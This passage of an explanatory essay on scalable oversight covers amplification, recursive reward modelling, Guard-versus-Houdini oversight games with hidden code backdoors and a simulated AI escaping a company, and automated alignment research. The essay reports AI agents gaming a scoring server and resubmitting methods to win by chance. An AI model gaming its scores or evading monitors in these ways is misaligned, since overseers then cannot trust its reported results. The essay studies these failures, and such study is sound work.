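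The company could look for such a limit by giving the same debates about past billing changes to experienced engineers, new engineers and non-programmers. If the non-programmers judged almost as well as the experienced engineers, losing some programming skill would matter less. If only the experienced engineers did well, the company would have to maintain their skill for the debates to remain useful. It could test whether judging debates erodes that skill with the same kind of before-and-after trial as for AI reviewers.

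## Can human judgement be passed along a chain of AI overseers?

Human judgement may pass along a chain of AI overseers, but researchers have mostly tested single links of such a chain, or toy versions in which a program played the person. In the full chain, a person supervises an AI system she can still judge, that system helps to supervise a stronger one, and so on up to systems that no person could judge alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

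In a debate, the engineer still decides on the billing change herself. At the far end of a chain, she may never see the change, and her judgement affects it only through what earlier systems learned from her. A chain is also more fragile than layers of review, because every link has to work, while only one layer has to catch a fault.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training an AI on answers that a person reaches with the AI's own help:

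1. The person takes a question that is too hard for her and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current AI answers it. She can ask several such questions, each in light of the earlier answers.
3. She combines the results into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the AI to give that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI, which can now handle harder questions.

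At first the AI's answers are useless, so the engineer works alone and the AI learns to copy her simplest answers. Later she mostly coordinates copies of the AI. To judge a new pricing system, for example, she might ask one copy which customers would pay more and another how the system treats refunds, then decide whether the differences are acceptable.

The human overseer uses her judgement to choose the questions and weigh the answers, and the method has no outside score to correct her. For her judgement to survive a round, she and several copies of the AI must together outperform a single copy, her questions must cover what matters, and the AI must learn the combined answer accurately. Christiano and colleagues think the first condition is realistic because organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of an AI have no office politics. The improvement can also be small.

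The method was tested on five kinds of puzzle. One was like working out where a card ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find the card's position after 40 shuffles, the AI can find its position after 20 and then ask where another 20 would take it. The AI learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, while the usual method needed tens of millions of correct answers.

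But a hand-written program that always split the puzzle correctly took the person's place. Christiano and colleagues say the experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. In the experiment, accuracy also fell slightly at each step, because a combined answer is right only if several smaller answers are. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time on each set of 20 shuffles, and its errors are independent, it is right only 96 percent of the time on 40 shuffles.

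*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which the person also inspects the AI at intervals during training. But the AI helps her inspect it, so it influences what she sees.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on a common training method, in which a developer trains a reward model to predict a person's feedback and then trains an AI agent to earn high scores from that model. In the recursive version, the trained agent helps the person evaluate the work of the next agent, which learns a harder task. That agent can then help evaluate the work of the one after it.

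Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and assess every draft, so earlier agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The subscription company could begin with an agent that lists the customers affected by a billing change. The engineer can check these lists by hand. The agent's lists then help her judge a second agent that writes the changes.

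Here the person gives feedback at every level, but does a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level. Leike and colleagues expect her to leave more details to the earlier agents as she comes to trust them. Her judgement can be passed along only if evaluating the work is easier than producing it, and each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps to evaluate.

The evaluation also has to be complete. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the next agent may handle it in any way that earns a high score. An engineer who forgets that refunds have their own rules won't ask a helper to check them. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions, which would help with refunds in general but not with a rule that nobody wrote down.

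Errors may accumulate along a chain of AI overseers. A small mistake in one agent could cause a larger one in the next, though the training could include checks that reduce it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that each level relies on feedback from the level below, so an early mistake can pass up to the highest level.

### Many short links or a few long ones

Suppose a chain has five links and each works 90 percent of the time. If the links are independent, all five work at once 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole chain to work 90 percent of the time, each link would have to work 97.9 percent of the time.

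If the links aren't independent, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two links ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they always fail together. Shared errors would therefore make this chain succeed more often, even though they make extra layers of review less useful.

A shorter chain has fewer links that can fail, but each overseer supervises a system further beyond its own ability. Two independent links are more reliable than these five only if each works more than 77 percent of the time. To choose a length, the company has to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens.

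### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels and colleagues estimate this with games between two AI models. One, which they call the Guard, tries to oversee the other, called Houdini, whose instructions are to defeat the oversight. Each model receives one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

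1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, a 9 percent chance when it is rated 400 points lower, and a 91 percent chance when it is rated 400 points higher.

The researchers then relate these ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model can't play any better.

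To model a chain, they divide the gap in general ability into equal steps. The AI overseen at one step becomes the overseer at the next, and the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances that each step works. The table applies their formula to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability.

| Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
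|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% |

Dividing this gap into several steps helps only if the task favours the overseer, and even then only modestly. Engels and colleagues show that for tasks that favour the overseer very strongly, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability, so longer chains make sense for much wider gaps.

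The study covered four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two AI debaters. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens. The last column gives the estimated success of oversight across a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

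| Game | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the result for that game is less encouraging than it looks. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps, because the game favours Houdini more as models become more able.

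### How far to trust these estimates

The success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines, because the strongest and weakest models in the study differed by only 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards, far below the 90 percent failure rate predicted for a 400-point gap.

The stronger Houdinis in that game won more often because they more often produced a program that passed its tests and contained a working fault. The Guards were about as likely to notice a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one, so the game is only weak evidence that more able AIs write code whose faults are harder to find.

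The researchers tested only single steps and multiplied the results. In a real chain, an overseer that misunderstood a refund rule could pass the misunderstanding on, or a later system could correct it. They also assumed that an AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once another has successfully overseen it. Catching an AI's hidden fault does not make that AI good at finding faults in the next one's work, so a developer would also have to correct the AI and confirm that the correction worked.

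Most of the subscription company's problems are honest mistakes, which nobody designs to escape notice, so oversight might succeed more often there than in these games. The games also had no human overseers, so they can't show how well the engineer would do at the first link. The researchers ran most of the games in early 2025 with models that are now old, so the differences between current overseers and the systems they check may follow another pattern.

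The broader approach is still useful because it could give the company a failure rate to weigh against the harm a failure would cause. Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk returns each time the process is repeated. If the company builds a new chain for each new model and each chain has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one has failed passes 50 percent by the seventh chain.

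### Training on an AI's judgement

Developers already use parts of these proposals in training. In Constitutional AI, people write principles and an AI uses them to give feedback on another model's answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) summarises the original work by Bai and colleagues (2022) as showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. People express their judgement in the principles, and the AI then interprets them in each case. AI reviewers do not always follow written criteria, so the AI may not always follow the principles either.

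Another approach, weak-to-strong training, has a weaker model teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a system beyond their ability. The student can end up better than its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the teacher's examples mainly show it what the task is. Researchers measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

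gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI to try to improve this kind of training. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. Their best method recovered 94 percent on new mathematics tasks but only 47 percent on coding. The method made no significant difference when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The company tested only one method there, with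 a simple scoring system, so better results remain possible.

A server judged the agents' success by comparing the student's performance with known answers. Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, because it was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. The researchers disqualified these entries, which they could do only because they understood what the agents had done. At the end of a long chain, there may be no known answers to compare against and nobody who understands the methods.

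### Who judged the automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader study. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or revealing personal information. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour.

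The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours the humans worked on. The comparison favoured the agents because each person had at most eight hours and could not try an idea and revise it, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Judging was mostly automatic, with fixed rules scoring some tests and AI models scoring others. The agents never saw the test questions, and their leading methods also did better than the untrained models on a separate test the agents did not know about. An auditing tool called Petri then put the models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. People chose the ten behaviours and the rules of the contest, so human judgement entered mainly through the choice of what to measure. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference to the results.

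Copies of Opus 4.8 also monitored the agents. One read each method's code before it ran, and another checked the records afterwards for cheating. The reviewers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 percent), mostly agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. However, the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the reviewers found, and they may share the agents' blind spots because they are copies of the same model.

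One experiment came close to a real link in a chain. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but the gap in general capability between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a capability index, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The researchers used the Petri audit both to guide the attempts and to report the result, so the best of the 50 scores is probably a little too high. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

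They also limit their claims to behaviour that existing tests can measure, and cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its mistakes pass. Claude's success is therefore good evidence for tasks like the sorting routine, but much weaker evidence for tasks like the refund rules.

As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They presumably mean methods such as debate or iterated amplification and exclude training on AI feedback, which developers do use. Companies may use debate or amplification without disclosing it.

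### When the person at the start loses skill

A decline in the engineer's skill affects a chain differently depending on where she takes part. Suppose a chain has five links that each work 90 percent of the time. If she judges only the first, and her decline lowers its success to 60 percent, the chain works 39 percent of the time instead of 59. If she gives feedback at every level, as in recursive reward modelling, a smaller decline does more damage. If it lowers each link's success to 80 percent, the chain works only 33 percent of the time.

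In the first case, the later links may work as intended and still produce the wrong result. If the engineer mistakenly approves refunds in the wrong currency, the first AI can learn to approve them, and each later system can learn the same standard. Checking whether each system agrees with its overseer would not reveal the mistake.

Some of the engineer's mistakes may disappear along the chain. A strong student model can recognise that a few examples don't fit the rest, so an occasional slip when she is tired need not affect it much. A kind of fault that she always misses is more serious, because her verdicts contain no sign that it is a fault.

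The company could try to preserve her judgement before it fades. In iterated amplification, a separate model learns to imitate how a person chooses questions and combines answers, which saves that person time. The company could train such a model on the decisions of engineers who learned their work before AI did most of it. But Christiano and colleagues had to keep updating their imitator during training, because the AI's answers changed as it improved and the imitator had not seen the new ones before. The company would still need skilled people to supply new decisions and to say when the pricing rules had changed.

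None of these experiments measured what happens when the person at the start of the chain gets worse at judging. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program, and the weak teacher in Anthropic's study was a model of fixed ability. The closest evidence on people is the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues, which suggests that people will be able to add less as models improve, even if the people lose no skill.

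Researchers could measure the effect with past billing changes whose faults they know. They could train one small model on verdicts from practised engineers and another on verdicts from engineers who had long relied on AI. Each small model would train a larger one, which would train a still larger one, and the researchers would count the faults each model missed. If the difference between the two chains shrank with each link, the later models would be correcting the weaker engineers' mistakes. If it stayed the same or grew, the company could not use a chain to make up for the skill its engineers had lost.
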